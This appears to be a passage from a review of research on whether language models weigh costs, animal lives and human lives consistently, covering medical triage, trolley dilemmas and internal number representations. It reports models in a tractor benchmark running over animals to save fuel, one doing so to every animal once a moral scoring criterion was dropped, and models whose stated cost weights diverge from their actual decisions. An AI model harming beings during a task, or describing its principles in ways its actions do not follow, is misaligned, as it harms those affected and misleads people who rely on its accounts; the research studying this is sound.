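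The Claude models' errors matter more when the stated ratio is low than when it is high. If a model behaves as if the ratio were 30 when the prompt states 100, its threshold is about 0.03 instead of 0.01, so it makes the wrong decision only for the few patients whose probability lies between those values. If it behaves as if the ratio were 0.3 when the prompt states 0.1, its threshold is 0.77 instead of 0.91, which could affect many more patients. High implied ratios are also hard to measure, because a threshold of 0.01 implies a ratio of 99 and a threshold of 0.02 implies 49. A model that rounds its probabilities to the nearest hundredth could therefore appear to use a ratio of about 50 when the prompt states 100.

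Yamin and colleagues also checked how well a single threshold describes each model. Generally, 80 to 100 percent of a model's decisions matched the rule of referring every patient above its implied threshold. Such agreement is good evidence of a stable rule when a model refers some patients and not others. It is much weaker evidence when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer, because a model that refers every patient fits a threshold of zero perfectly.

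The prompts also gave the models a lot of help. According to the methods section, the prompts conveyed the ratio in ordinary language, but in the published template the two costs are listed as numbers, and the model is told that it has training in decision analysis and must minimise the expected cost. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can do a calculation that the prompt describes. A model that passes might not do the calculation when a user says only that missing an emergency would be much worse than a wasted trip.

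### What models do when no ratio is stated

When the prompt gave no costs, the models' decisions implied ratios that ranged from moderately to strongly in favour of safety, meaning that the models treated a missed emergency as worse than a needless referral. The ratios differed between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. The change with reasoning level is harder to reconcile with the idea that a model has a fixed view of how bad a missed emergency is. More reasoning might improve the model's estimate of the patient's risk, but the implied ratio is supposed to describe how the model acts on that estimate.

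The earlier test of ChatGPT Health seems to show the opposite. The service sent only 48 percent of the clear emergencies to the emergency department, and about 10 percent of the patients who didn't need to go. Yamin and colleagues describe this as strongly favouring resource savings over safety. They could not test the service directly. It reportedly used GPT-5-mini, but its instructions are secret and that version is no longer available.

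Both results could be correct, because a model can be cautious relative to its own probabilities and still miss many emergencies. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 0.1 probability of needing emergency care, when 40 percent of them need it, and refers only patients above 0.2. Its implied ratio is 4, which favours safety, but it refers no one in this group. Most of the models estimated probabilities poorly in this sense, although they ranked patients by risk very well. A hospital that wants a certain balance of mistakes may therefore have to give the model a different ratio from the one it believes in. The researchers suggest choosing that ratio by testing the model on a sample of the hospital's own reviewed cases.

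Stating a ratio also seems to have done more than change how GPT-5-mini weighed missed emergencies against needless referrals. When the prompt stated a ratio of 5 or 10, the share of clear emergencies that the model caught rose by roughly 50 percent, without more needless referrals. Lowering the threshold for referral would normally increase both. The researchers note that, at the same rate of needless referrals, a single threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did. The stated ratio may have helped by leading GPT-5-mini to use its own estimates more consistently. However, the result comes from only 64 vignettes, and since each case had 16 versions, they presumably cover just four emergencies.

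### An earlier study with a third option

Two months earlier, some of the same researchers had reached a less favourable conclusion in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical questions, such as whether a patient has diabetes or whether a crying infant has colic. Each model could answer yes or no, or defer the diagnosis.

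Giving the model the option to defer, at its own cost, creates a second threshold. Suppose a false positive costs 1, a false negative costs 5 and deferring costs 0.3. If p is the probability that the correct answer is yes, answering no has an expected cost of 5p and answering yes has an expected cost of 1 − p. The model should answer no when p is below 0.06, defer when p is between 0.06 and 0.7, and answer yes when p is above 0.7.

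When the prompt stated the three costs, the implied ratios usually moved towards the stated ones, but by very uneven amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning landed close to the stated ratio more often than the other models, but its ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of the settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 25 percent and often stopped short of the stated ratio. DeepSeek R1 moved the wrong way most often, and Llama most often overshot.

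Yamin and colleagues also asked the models what the relative costs of the three errors should be. The models' answers usually gave false negatives a higher cost relative to false positives than their decisions implied. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the best decision under four sets of conditions. The first column uses the weights the model recommended, and each of the others uses the weights that best explain the model's choices in that column's condition.

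| Model | Recommended weights | No costs stated | Costs stated | Own probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 77.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 77.3% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 73.7% | 94.5% |

The "costs stated" column shows that some set of weights explains about three quarters of each model's decisions after the prompt. Those weights may not be the ones in the prompt, so the column doesn't measure how closely the models followed the stated costs.

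The first column shows that a model's stated weights are a poor guide to its decisions. The model was asked what the costs should be in a system someone is designing, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between what it recommends and what it does. People show this difference too. But some gaps are extreme. In the diabetes cases, the weights that GPT-5 recommended with minimal reasoning explained none of its decisions, while the best-fitting weights explained 98.6 percent. This would happen if it gave almost every patient the same answer and its recommended weights called for a different one. The researchers report that when no costs were stated, some models deferred almost every time.

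The results in the last column are harder to reconcile with fixed weights. Here the researchers took the probability that a model had given in a separate query and added it to the decision prompt. A model that already used its own estimate would decide as before, but the models deferred less often and their implied weights changed substantially. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the share of decisions consistent with its implied weights rose from 74.6 to 100 percent. Including the number apparently led the model to do a calculation that it had not been doing, or had been doing differently.

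Differences in the task and the prompt probably explain the two studies' different conclusions better than the difference in models does. GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5, followed the stated ratios closely in the triage study when it reasoned first. The full-sized GPT-5 did worse in the earlier study, even with high reasoning.

In the earlier study, the prompt listed the costs but never told the model to minimise them. It first asked whether the model could make a decision, given the costs, and then what it would decide if it had to. A model might take the first question to be about its confidence and ignore the cost of deferring. The option to defer also makes the ratio between the two errors harder to estimate, because a model that defers on most patients leaves few yes-or-no choices to measure. Consistent with this, wrong-way movements were more common for this ratio than for the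 cost of deferring.

A further analysis suggests that the stated costs changed the models' weights, though often to the wrong values. The researchers calculated how much each model's losses would fall if it kept its probabilities but adopted the stated costs exactly. This prediction correlated with the actual improvement at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they instead used the weights implied by the model's choices after the prompt, but some of the rise is automatic because the second prediction is calculated from the same choices it is meant to explain.

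A model whose decisions change too little when the cost ratio changes may be responding to which error is worse without working out how much difference the ratio should make. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison that could help to test this. Its prompts state how the costs of the two errors compare and ask models to classify a patient's risk of diabetes. One version adds a hint to err towards "high" or "low" when uncertain, which gives the direction but not the threshold. If a model given the costs without the hint does no better than when it is given no costs, it isn't using the ratio.

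### Paying fuel to spare an animal

The medical prompts state how bad each error is, but *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) gives only the fuel needed to spare an animal. In it, models drive tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal is in the way, the tractor stops, and the model can drive over it using no extra fuel or swerve, which usually takes 2 units. The prompt never states what an animal's life is worth, so there is no exact answer, but a model that weighs fuel against animals' lives should spare fewer animals as swerving takes more fuel.

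The researchers varied the price for six models. Claude Sonnet 5 responded most clearly. It ran down 17 percent of the animals at a price of 1 and 38.7 percent at a price of 8. Doubling the price raised the share it killed by roughly 40 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra also killed more animals at each higher price, but still spared about 95 percent at the highest. The effect was statistically significant for four of the six models and small for most.

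A model with one fixed exchange rate between fuel and animals would swerve at every price up to some limit and never above it. Sonnet 5's gradual rise doesn't fit this pattern, though it could be an average over animals that the model values differently. All nine models in the main experiment killed wild animals more often than farm animals. Some models also drove over animals when swerving was free, although a model that puts any value on an animal's life should always swerve in that case.

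It is also unclear why the extra fuel should matter much. Every tractor started with enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting anything, and none ever ran out. Brazilek and colleagues point out that a model doesn't have this information when it decides. A model that saves fuel may therefore be guarding against a shortage, or may just be avoiding any stated downside.

The instructions affected Terra's choices much more than the price of a swerve did. In the main experiment, the prompt stated that the researchers would score the crew partly on whether it behaved morally, a criterion that did not mention animals. Terra hit 0.4 percent of the animals under this prompt and all of them when the researchers removed the moral criterion. Raising the price from its lowest to its highest value changed Terra's rate by only about 4 percentage points.

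Even instructions unrelated to morality affected the models' decisions. When the prompt included the moral criterion, adding four lines about how to operate the tractor raised Sonnet 5's rate from about 3 to 18 percent, almost as much as an eightfold increase in the price did. The new lines repeated that driving over things is free, but the prompt already said this elsewhere. The length of the prompt doesn't explain the change, because adding an equally long block with no rules in it had no such effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model the researchers tested it on.

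Two other recent papers on medical choices don't vary a price or a quantity, so they can't show whether models stay consistent when the numbers change. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) varies what a patient did or knew before falling ill, and *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses 208 separate stories.

### From triage to trolleys

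A researcher could also state the missing weight in a sacrificial dilemma, for example by telling the model that each death the agent causes is w times as bad as each death the agent fails to prevent, and asking it to minimise total harm. The correct answer is then to act when the number of deaths prevented (b) exceeds w times the number caused (c), so the threshold for the ratio of b to c is w. Setting w to 1 gives the strict utilitarian's answers.

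Stating w in the prompt would be a useful control for all the dilemma experiments. Suppose a model rejects 14/10 in an ordinary prompt but answers every case correctly when w is stated. It can do the arithmetic, so its ordinary answer probably reflects a different weight or a failure to do the calculation unprompted. If the model also fails when w is stated, its ordinary answer is weaker evidence of its values, because it might not be able to apply the weight it has.

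But a model can follow a stated weight without holding one itself. In the triage study, GPT-5.4 acted as if needless referrals were much worse than missed emergencies when the prompt said so, and as if the reverse were true when the prompt said that instead. To hold a weight, a model would have to apply the same one when the prompt doesn't supply one, and keep it when irrelevant details change. The evidence on that is less encouraging, since the implied weights shifted when the reasoning level changed, when the prompt included the model's own probability, and when it included a few lines about driving a tractor.

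A model that follows a stated weight in triage might also not follow it when that requires killing someone. *CORDA* instructed its small models to put minimising harm first, which amounts to setting w at 1, and most still refused to push the man off the footbridge in the majority of runs. Those models may have been too small to follow any stated weight well, as GPT-5-mini was without reasoning. Or they may have been able to follow it but refused because of the act itself. Testing one model with the same stated weight in triage, lever and footbridge cases would distinguish these explanations, because the calculation is equally easy in all three.

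The triage experiments always concern one patient, so they also can't show whether a model that applies a ratio of 5 correctly to one life would also apply it correctly to a thousand. A first test could state the same ratio with different numbers, such as costs of 1 and 5 in one prompt and 1,000 and 5,000 in another. The threshold is 1/6 in both, so any difference between the answers would come from how the model handles the size of the numbers.

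## How models represent numbers

A model that accepts sacrificing one life to save five, but hesitates to sacrifice ten to save fourteen, may be responding to how it represents numbers rather than making a judgment about lives. If so, it would hesitate just as much to trade ten bricks for fourteen.

### Weber's law and the number line

Weber's law applies to numbers as well as to brightness. A person's Weber fraction is the smallest proportional difference she can notice. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can just tell 12 dots from 10 at a glance. She can easily tell 5 dots from 1 but not 104 from 100, although the difference is 4 in both cases.

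A common explanation is that people place numbers on a mental line according to their logarithms. On this line, the distance from 1 to 5 is ln 5 − ln 1, or 1.61, while the distance from 100 to 104 is 0.04. If a model's willingness to act depended on this distance, it would follow the ratio rule from the prediction grid.

### A logarithmic code inside the models

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Researchers can measure the distance between the hidden states for "10" and "100".

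Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct space numbers internally, and later added Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as a further check. The models read 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in five simple sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity". Cacioli averaged each number's hidden states over the sentences and measured the distance between the averages for every pair of numbers. This distance should grow with the difference between the two numbers if a model spaces them evenly, or with the difference between their logarithms if it spaces them logarithmically.

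The logarithm fitted much better than even spacing. In Llama's best layers it explained 83 to 88 percent of the variation in distance, compared with 14 to 32 percent. It fitted better in every layer in the second half of Llama and Mistral, and did so for durations and lengths too. In Qwen the logarithm fitted less closely, but still better than even spacing. Cacioli also tried the power formula n^a, which the compressing chooser uses, and found an exponent of about 0.01. An exponent that small makes the curve almost exactly logarithmic, and far more compressed than the square root in the prediction grid.

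The training text may explain this. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers in a collection of web pages and found that small numbers are far more common than large ones. Distinguishing 3 from 4 therefore improves a model's predictions of such text more than distinguishing 903 from 904. Cacioli didn't retrain a model on text with different numbers, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

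The pattern may also be clearest in very simple sentences. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, took numbers from ordinary web text and looked for a line running from ones to tens to hundreds and upwards. In two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, they saw no clear order and needed four or five dimensions to capture most of the variation. A trolley dilemma is more like web text than like "The number 50 is a quantity", so the pattern may be less clear there too.

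Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, studied only the numbers 1 to 9, in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math. They gave the models sentences for different tasks, such as "I have a total of 3 apples", and took the hidden states from a layer three quarters of the way through each model. People compare two numbers faster when the numbers are further apart, when their ratio is larger, and when both are small. Hu and colleagues looked for the same effects in the models, using the similarity of two hidden states as a stand-in for reaction time.

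Similarity closely followed both distance and ratio. But only the effect of size distinguishes a logarithmic line from an even one, because on an even line 8 and 9 are as far apart as 1 and 2. BERT showed this effect in every task that the researchers analysed for it, while Qwen2.5-Math showed it in sentences about a larger number but not a smaller one. A model with more mathematical training may therefore compress numbers in some tasks but not in others. Hu and colleagues didn't compare a logarithmic fit with a linear one or test whether the pattern affects what a model writes.

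### Whether the code drives the answers

A model can hold a pattern in its hidden states without using it. To test whether the model uses the pattern, researchers change the hidden states while the model is running and see whether its answer changes.

Cacioli found the direction in which hidden states move as numbers grow, then pushed the states along it while the models compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". In Llama's layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern is fairly weak, the push changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of a push in a random direction. In layer 23, where the pattern is strongest, the push had little more effect than a random one. This effect is listed as 0.1 points in Cacioli's results table but 1.1 in the text. The logarithmic pattern in Llama's later layers is therefore weak evidence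 about how the model compares numbers, although pushing in a single direction could miss a more complicated use of the pattern.

The models' answers didn't consistently follow the pattern either. In these mixed comparisons, Llama's accuracy rose from 75 percent when one quantity was 5 percent larger to 89 percent when it was three times as large. Qwen's accuracy also depended on the ratio between the quantities, but Mistral's depended more on the difference between them, even though its hidden states were just as logarithmic as Llama's.

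The causal evidence is better for how a model picks the larger of two numbers. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) traced the process in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using two-digit numbers. The model represents the size of each number along a single direction in its hidden state. One component copies the first number's size to the position of the second number, where the model adds the two representations. Some neurons then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and later neurons combine these partial results to determine which number is larger. Replacing the values along these directions with values from another prompt could change which number the model picked.

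A strict utilitarian needs only this comparison, since she just has to know whether b is larger than c. The experiment doesn't settle whether the code is logarithmic, because Hindupur and colleagues allow uneven spacing along each direction.

### Linear codes and digit codes

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) is compatible with the logarithmic result despite its title, though Cacioli presents it as a rival finding. Zhu, Dai and Sui trained their probes (simple formulas that read a number from a hidden state) to predict the number's logarithm. "Linearly" therefore means that a linear formula can recover the logarithm, not that the numbers are evenly spaced. When they pushed Mistral-7B's hidden state in the direction of larger numbers during addition, the model gave a larger answer up to 73 percent of the time.

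The spacing of numbers in the same model can also look logarithmic or linear depending on how it is measured. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured spacing with an index on which 1 means logarithmic and 10 means evenly spaced (linear). Mistral-7B scored 1.05 along the direction in which its hidden states varied most, but about 15, with a wide margin of error, along the direction that best matched the numbers themselves. A method that searches for evenly spaced numbers can therefore find them in hidden states whose main pattern is logarithmic. With the first method, five of the six models kept numbers mostly in order and scored between 0.54 and 1.33, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly kept them in order.

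In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent each digit of a number separately. Probes for the individual digits recovered all of a number's digits more than 90 percent of the time, while a similar probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1 percent of the time.

Llama's mistakes also fit a digit code better than Weber's law. Levy and Geva asked it to compare numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit. It was wrong 6 percent of the time when the units differed, 3 percent when the tens differed and 8 percent when the hundreds differed. Weber's law predicts the fewest mistakes for the hundreds, where the gap is largest. When Levy and Geva altered one digit in the hidden state, Llama wrote exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases and came close in about half. The digit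 code therefore has some influence on what the model writes, though it may not be the only code.

Cacioli argues that a number's digits matter less than its logarithmic size, but the variable in that analysis is only the number of digits, so it doesn't test whether models encode the value of each digit.

Other researchers have recovered exact numbers by looking for wave-like patterns. A set of waves with different periods can identify a number as the hands of a clock identify a time. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, could read almost every number from 0 to 999 from the list of values that a model starts with for each token, except in OLMo 2 32B. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found similar patterns in most layers when the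 numbers appeared in ordinary sentences. A model with this code still represents 100 and 104 differently, even if it also has a logarithmic code that puts them close together.

Models may represent numbers differently for different tasks. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that wave-like patterns contribute to addition but may not fully explain other tasks, such as division. These patterns may also matter less in newer models. According to *Beyond the Readout* (2026), the most wave-like directions account for 84 percent of the effect of changing a number's representation in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23 percent in Gemma4-12B-it.

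### How far confusion could go

The simplest way for a compressed code to affect a dilemma is by making a model misjudge which number is larger. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found that models can make this mistake when two numbers are in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven small models were right only 50 to 70 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 94 percent of the time and made more mistakes when the numbers were close. But when both numbers were in the same notation, as in most dilemmas, the models made no mistakes.

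Even a model with a human-like Weber fraction would rarely mistake which number is larger in the prediction grid's cases. Suppose it correctly picks the larger of two numbers 75 percent of the time when they differ by 20 percent, and its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It would be right about 56 percent of the time for 104 and 100, 89 percent for 14 and 10, and over 99 percent for 2 and 1. Such mistakes could affect its choices at 104 versus 100, but they can't explain why LLaMA-3.2-90B declined to act in about 40 percent of cases when acting would save ten people for each one killed.

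A compressed code could still matter if a model uses it to judge how much better one outcome is. Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe to estimate the logarithm of the ratio between two numbers from the hidden state at the end of the question. If a model based its willingness to act on this quantity, it would respond to the ratio at both 10/1 and 14/10. However, Yuchi and colleagues point out that reading a quantity from a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses it.

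### Three explanations and what they predict

If a model's response curve follows the ratio of lives saved to lives lost, the cause could be a compressed internal representation of numbers, memory of the famous trolley problem, in which one death saves five people, or arithmetic the model writes out in reasoning mode. The table shows the results we would expect from each.

| Explanation | Bricks instead of people | 4/1, 5/1 and 6/1 at the lever | 5/1 and 14/10 |
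|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed number code | Same curve | Smooth rise | More willing at 5/1 |
| Recall of the famous case | No jump at 5/1 | Jump at 5/1 | More willing at 5/1 |
| Arithmetic, following net benefit | Same answers | Acts every time | Acts in both |
| Arithmetic, overruled by a ban on killing | Acts whenever b exceeds c | Never acts | Acts in neither |

To test for a compressed number code, a researcher could ask the model whether to divert a falling beam from a pile of fourteen bricks to a pile of ten. This has the same numbers and structure as the lever case, but nobody dies. If the model always chooses to save the larger pile but doesn't always choose to save fourteen people over ten, its number code isn't the reason. It may have learned from human writing to give each further death less weight, or it may be weighing the deaths against a rule about killing.

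The standard answer is to act in the lever case but not to push in the footbridge case. A model that recalls both answers should be unusually willing to act at exactly 5/1 at the lever and unusually unwilling at exactly 5/1 on the footbridge. If the model used a number code instead, its willingness to act would rise smoothly through 5/1 in both stories. Recall should also weaken at 10/2, which has the same ratio but isn't the famous case.

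A model that writes out its arithmetic won't necessarily use the ratio. For 14/10, it could write "14 − 10 = 4" and act because the result is positive, or write "14 ÷ 10 = 1.4" and decline because the ratio is below a threshold of 2. Only the second calculation would produce answers that follow the ratio. The written steps show which calculation the model made, but that calculation may not have determined its answer. A researcher could check by changing the 4 to −4 in the written reasoning and letting the model continue. If the model corrects the error, the test is inconclusive. If it leaves the −4 and still acts, the subtraction probably didn't determine its answer.

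### What researchers have tested on moral questions

None of the number studies above involved choices between lives. The closest moral evidence for a shared number code is that logarithmic curves fit GPT-4o's utilities for more than one kind of good, but those experiments involved no sacrifice and didn't examine hidden states. The flat curves some models produced with pictures are a reason for caution, because those models could read the numbers but hardly used them.

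The dilemma experiments can't show whether models are recalling the five-for-one case, because they don't test the neighboring ratios, 4:1 and 6:1. The Moral Dilemma Simulation uses ratios of 2:1, 5:1 and 10:1, and Samway and colleagues compare one person with two or five. In both, a jump at exactly five would look like part of an ordinary rise.

Researchers have tested written arithmetic the most, though only indirectly. Models in the self-driving car dilemmas saved the larger group more often when they reasoned before deciding, and GPT-5-mini followed stated cost ratios in medical triage only when it reasoned first. Both results are consistent with the idea that writing out a calculation helps. But reasoning could also lead a model to recall a familiar case or a moral rule, and neither experiment changed the written numbers to see whether the decision would change too.

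## What inconsistency would reveal about a model's moral reasoning

Suppose a model gives the same answer whether a sacrifice saves two people or two hundred, or changes its answer when a researcher relabels the options. A critic might conclude that the model doesn't weigh lives at all. The argument has two premises:

1. A reasoner who weighs outcomes gives different answers when the outcomes change.
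2. The model's answers don't change when the outcomes do, or they change with something else.

The conclusion is that the model doesn't weigh outcomes.

### Where the argument is weak

A strict utilitarian is a counterexample to the first premise, because she answers yes whether killing one person would save two or 200. The premise holds only for changes large enough to alter the verdict. For her, that means the ratio of lives saved to lives lost must cross 1:1. For a threshold deontologist, who permits killing only to prevent a catastrophe, no change within an ordinary trolley case would be large enough.

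The claim that the model's answers don't change can also be wrong, because small effects are easy to miss. If a model's true rate of acting rises from 45 to 55 percent, a researcher who collects 100 replies per case will find no statistically significant difference about 70 percent of the time. Averaging over many stories can hide other changes, as the aggregation artifact shows.

If a model's answers change with something other than the outcomes, such as the labels, this shows only that the answers don't depend on outcomes alone. The model may still be weighing lives, just as a teacher who marks more harshly when she is tired may still be responding to the quality of the essays.

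The conclusion also applies only to the conditions tested. In medical triage, GPT-5-mini followed the stated cost ratios only when it reasoned first. A researcher who saw only the answers it gave without reasoning first would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't weigh the two errors.

Asking how likely the result would be under each explanation is more useful. Suppose a model answers no at 1:5, 1:1, 5:1 and 50:1. A strict utilitarian would almost never do this, so the answers are strong evidence against that explanation. But a ban on killing, a policy of refusing to recommend killing and a habit of saying "no" would each produce these answers nearly every time, so a researcher who thought these three equally likely before the test should still think so afterwards.

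To separate these explanations, she needs cases where they predict different answers. She could ask the model whether to rescue fourteen strangers instead of ten when there is time to reach only one group. A model with the habit will still say no, but the ban and the refusal policy don't apply because nobody has to kill anyone. She could then ask whether the original sacrifice is permissible, since a model that only avoids giving advice about killing might say yes.

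### Performance and competence

A model could pass every test without weighing lives, by repeating what people usually write about such cases. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, discussed this problem in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they distinguish moral performance (giving morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving those answers because of the morally relevant considerations). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes their worry as the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath.

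Some people use "moral competence" in a stricter sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current models lack it if only agents with motivation, responsibility and concern for others can have it. Haas and colleagues define the term less strictly, and researchers can test for competence in their sense by changing one detail of a case at a time.

Some changes to a case should alter a model's answer and others shouldn't. In UAB Reporter's example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues also want researchers to use unfamiliar cases, since models have read the familiar ones and the commentary on them, and to repeat each case in different wordings and formats. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, doesn't believe that current models have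 moral competence but thinks future ones might.

This standard is harder to apply to the number of lives, because moral theories differ on whether the number is relevant. A flat response curve may come from an absolute ban on killing, so it isn't always a failure of competence. But no serious moral theory makes the right choice depend on whether the options are called "1" and "2" or "A" and "B", so a model whose verdict depends on the labels fails the standard whichever theory is true.

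### A test with points instead of lives

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used a bargaining game to distinguish answers a model recalls from those it calculates. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything, so accepting any offer above zero gets her more points. People still tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. A model that does the same might be responding to unfairness, or it might be reproducing accounts of the experiment from its training data.

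Bin Tareaf changed the game so that the responder gets 40 points for rejecting. A responder who wants as many points as possible should now reject every offer below 40, while one who repeats the human result should still start accepting offers at about a third of the points. The two explanations predict different choices only for offers between roughly 30 and 40. In the original design, the same model made and received the offers, and seven of nine models never faced an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave the models a fixed set of nine offers between 10 and 50 points in both versions of the game.

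Of the twelve models, only R1-Distill set its threshold for accepting an offer at the amount that rejecting paid. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95 percent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. It was also the only model with reasoning training. Two models moved their thresholds in the wrong direction, and Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when rejecting would have paid 40.

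Bin Tareaf describes two more models as moving only part of the way, but that may understate the change in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. Its threshold rose from 33 to 40, and at an offer of exactly 40 the responder gets the same amount whether she accepts or rejects.

Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game. When rejecting an offer earned 40 points, it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which were worth less than rejecting. Bin Tareaf calls this the clearest case of a memorised boundary, because the model's cutoff matches the human threshold instead of the 40 points.

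Slight generosity could also explain Qwen3-32B's choices. Suppose a responder gives the other player's points an eighth of the weight she gives her own. Accepting 30 is then worth 30 + 70/8, or 38.75, which is less than the 40 she gets for rejecting. Accepting 33 is worth 33 + 67/8, or about 41.4, so she accepts. In the ordinary game, she accepts every offer. If Qwen3-32B did too, generosity would explain its choices as well as memory does. Raising the payment for rejecting to 60 would distinguish the two explanations, because a remembered threshold would stay at about 30 while the generous responder's would rise to about 54.

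Another of Bin Tareaf's games makes memory a more plausible explanation. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, people often stop cooperating in the last round. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always had the higher payoff. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of the final rounds. Neither generosity nor the payoffs can explain those defections.

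These models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so their scores are weak evidence about today's leading models. The method would work on any model, because it needs only a case where memory and calculation give different answers.

### Five patterns and how to read them

The table applies the same approach to sacrificial dilemmas. Each pattern has one interpretation in which the model may be reasoning well and another in which it isn't weighing the lives at stake.

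| Pattern | Innocent reading | Damaging reading | Test to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat curve | A ban on killing, or a refusal policy | The model doesn't use the numbers | Same numbers in a rescue where nobody has to kill |
| Curve follows the ratio | A moral view about ratios, or doubt about the rescue | Compressed numbers, or repetition of human answers | Bricks instead of people, and unfamiliar stories |
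| Threshold stays put | A fixed weight on killing | A remembered boundary | Halve the chance that the rescue works |
| Threshold moves with wording | The new wording asks something different | Noise, or a habit of picking one label | Change only the labels or their order |
| Explanation cites the sum, verdict ignores it | Something else outweighed the sum | The explanation played no part in the verdict | Change the sum in the written reasoning |

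What a flat curve reveals depends on how often the model acts. A ban on killing could not explain why LLaVA-v1.6-34B chose to act in nearly every picture, but a flat curve near zero may just reflect a firm rule. Sauter and Schirmer gave 22 models dilemmas that each tested a moral rule, such as "do not kill", and 19 of the models usually followed the rule. For most providers, newer models followed the rules more firmly.

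However, few of these models seem to treat the rules as absolute. When Sauter and Schirmer added a phrase stressing the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater loss of life, nearly all the models became more willing to break it. Models that had kept firmly to the rule moved about as much as the others. But the added phrases didn't change how many people were involved, so the models may have responded to the emphasis rather than the size of the benefit. Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models moved less than older ones, so if a newer model produces a flat curve, a firm rule is a more plausible explanation.

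A utilitarian who doubts that the rescue will work can produce a curve that follows the ratio, so such a curve isn't evidence of bad reasoning. Of the three explanations in the previous section, memory of human writing is the hardest to rule out, because a model that only predicted people's answers would also follow the ratio.

Unfamiliar cases can help test whether models rely on memory. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2025 study in which models generally did better than non-experts on published moral stories, while several did worse than people on new ones. We would expect this if the models had relied on memory. But the new stories also hid the morally relevant details among irrelevant ones, so the models may have had trouble finding them.

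A threshold that stays the same across wordings and stories is the best evidence of a stable moral weight, as long as no morally relevant detail changes. Suppose a model acts only if it can save at least three people for each one it kills. If the prompt then gives the rescue a 50% chance of working, the threshold should rise to six, because on average only three of the six would survive. A threshold that stays at three suggests that the model is repeating a memorized ratio, although it might also not have accepted the stated probability.

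When a threshold moves with the wording, the researcher has to check whether the new wording changed the question. Bin Tareaf separated changes to what the models were told, such as a selfish persona or an instruction to reason step by step, from changes to how the same information was presented. Changes to content significantly altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, and changes to presentation in 8 of 71. Most of the instability may therefore be defensible. The exceptions were large, though. Listing the two actions in reverse order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

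Other researchers have found similar effects in moral judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, report that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" strongly affected models' responses. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short, unrelated stories about things like a foul smell or a pleasant picnic before moral questions. Unpleasant stories made Llama-3.2-3B over 30 percent less likely on average to follow the moral rule, even in cases with a clear right answer. GPT-4.1 was much steadier, with no significant change in two of the three sets of questions.

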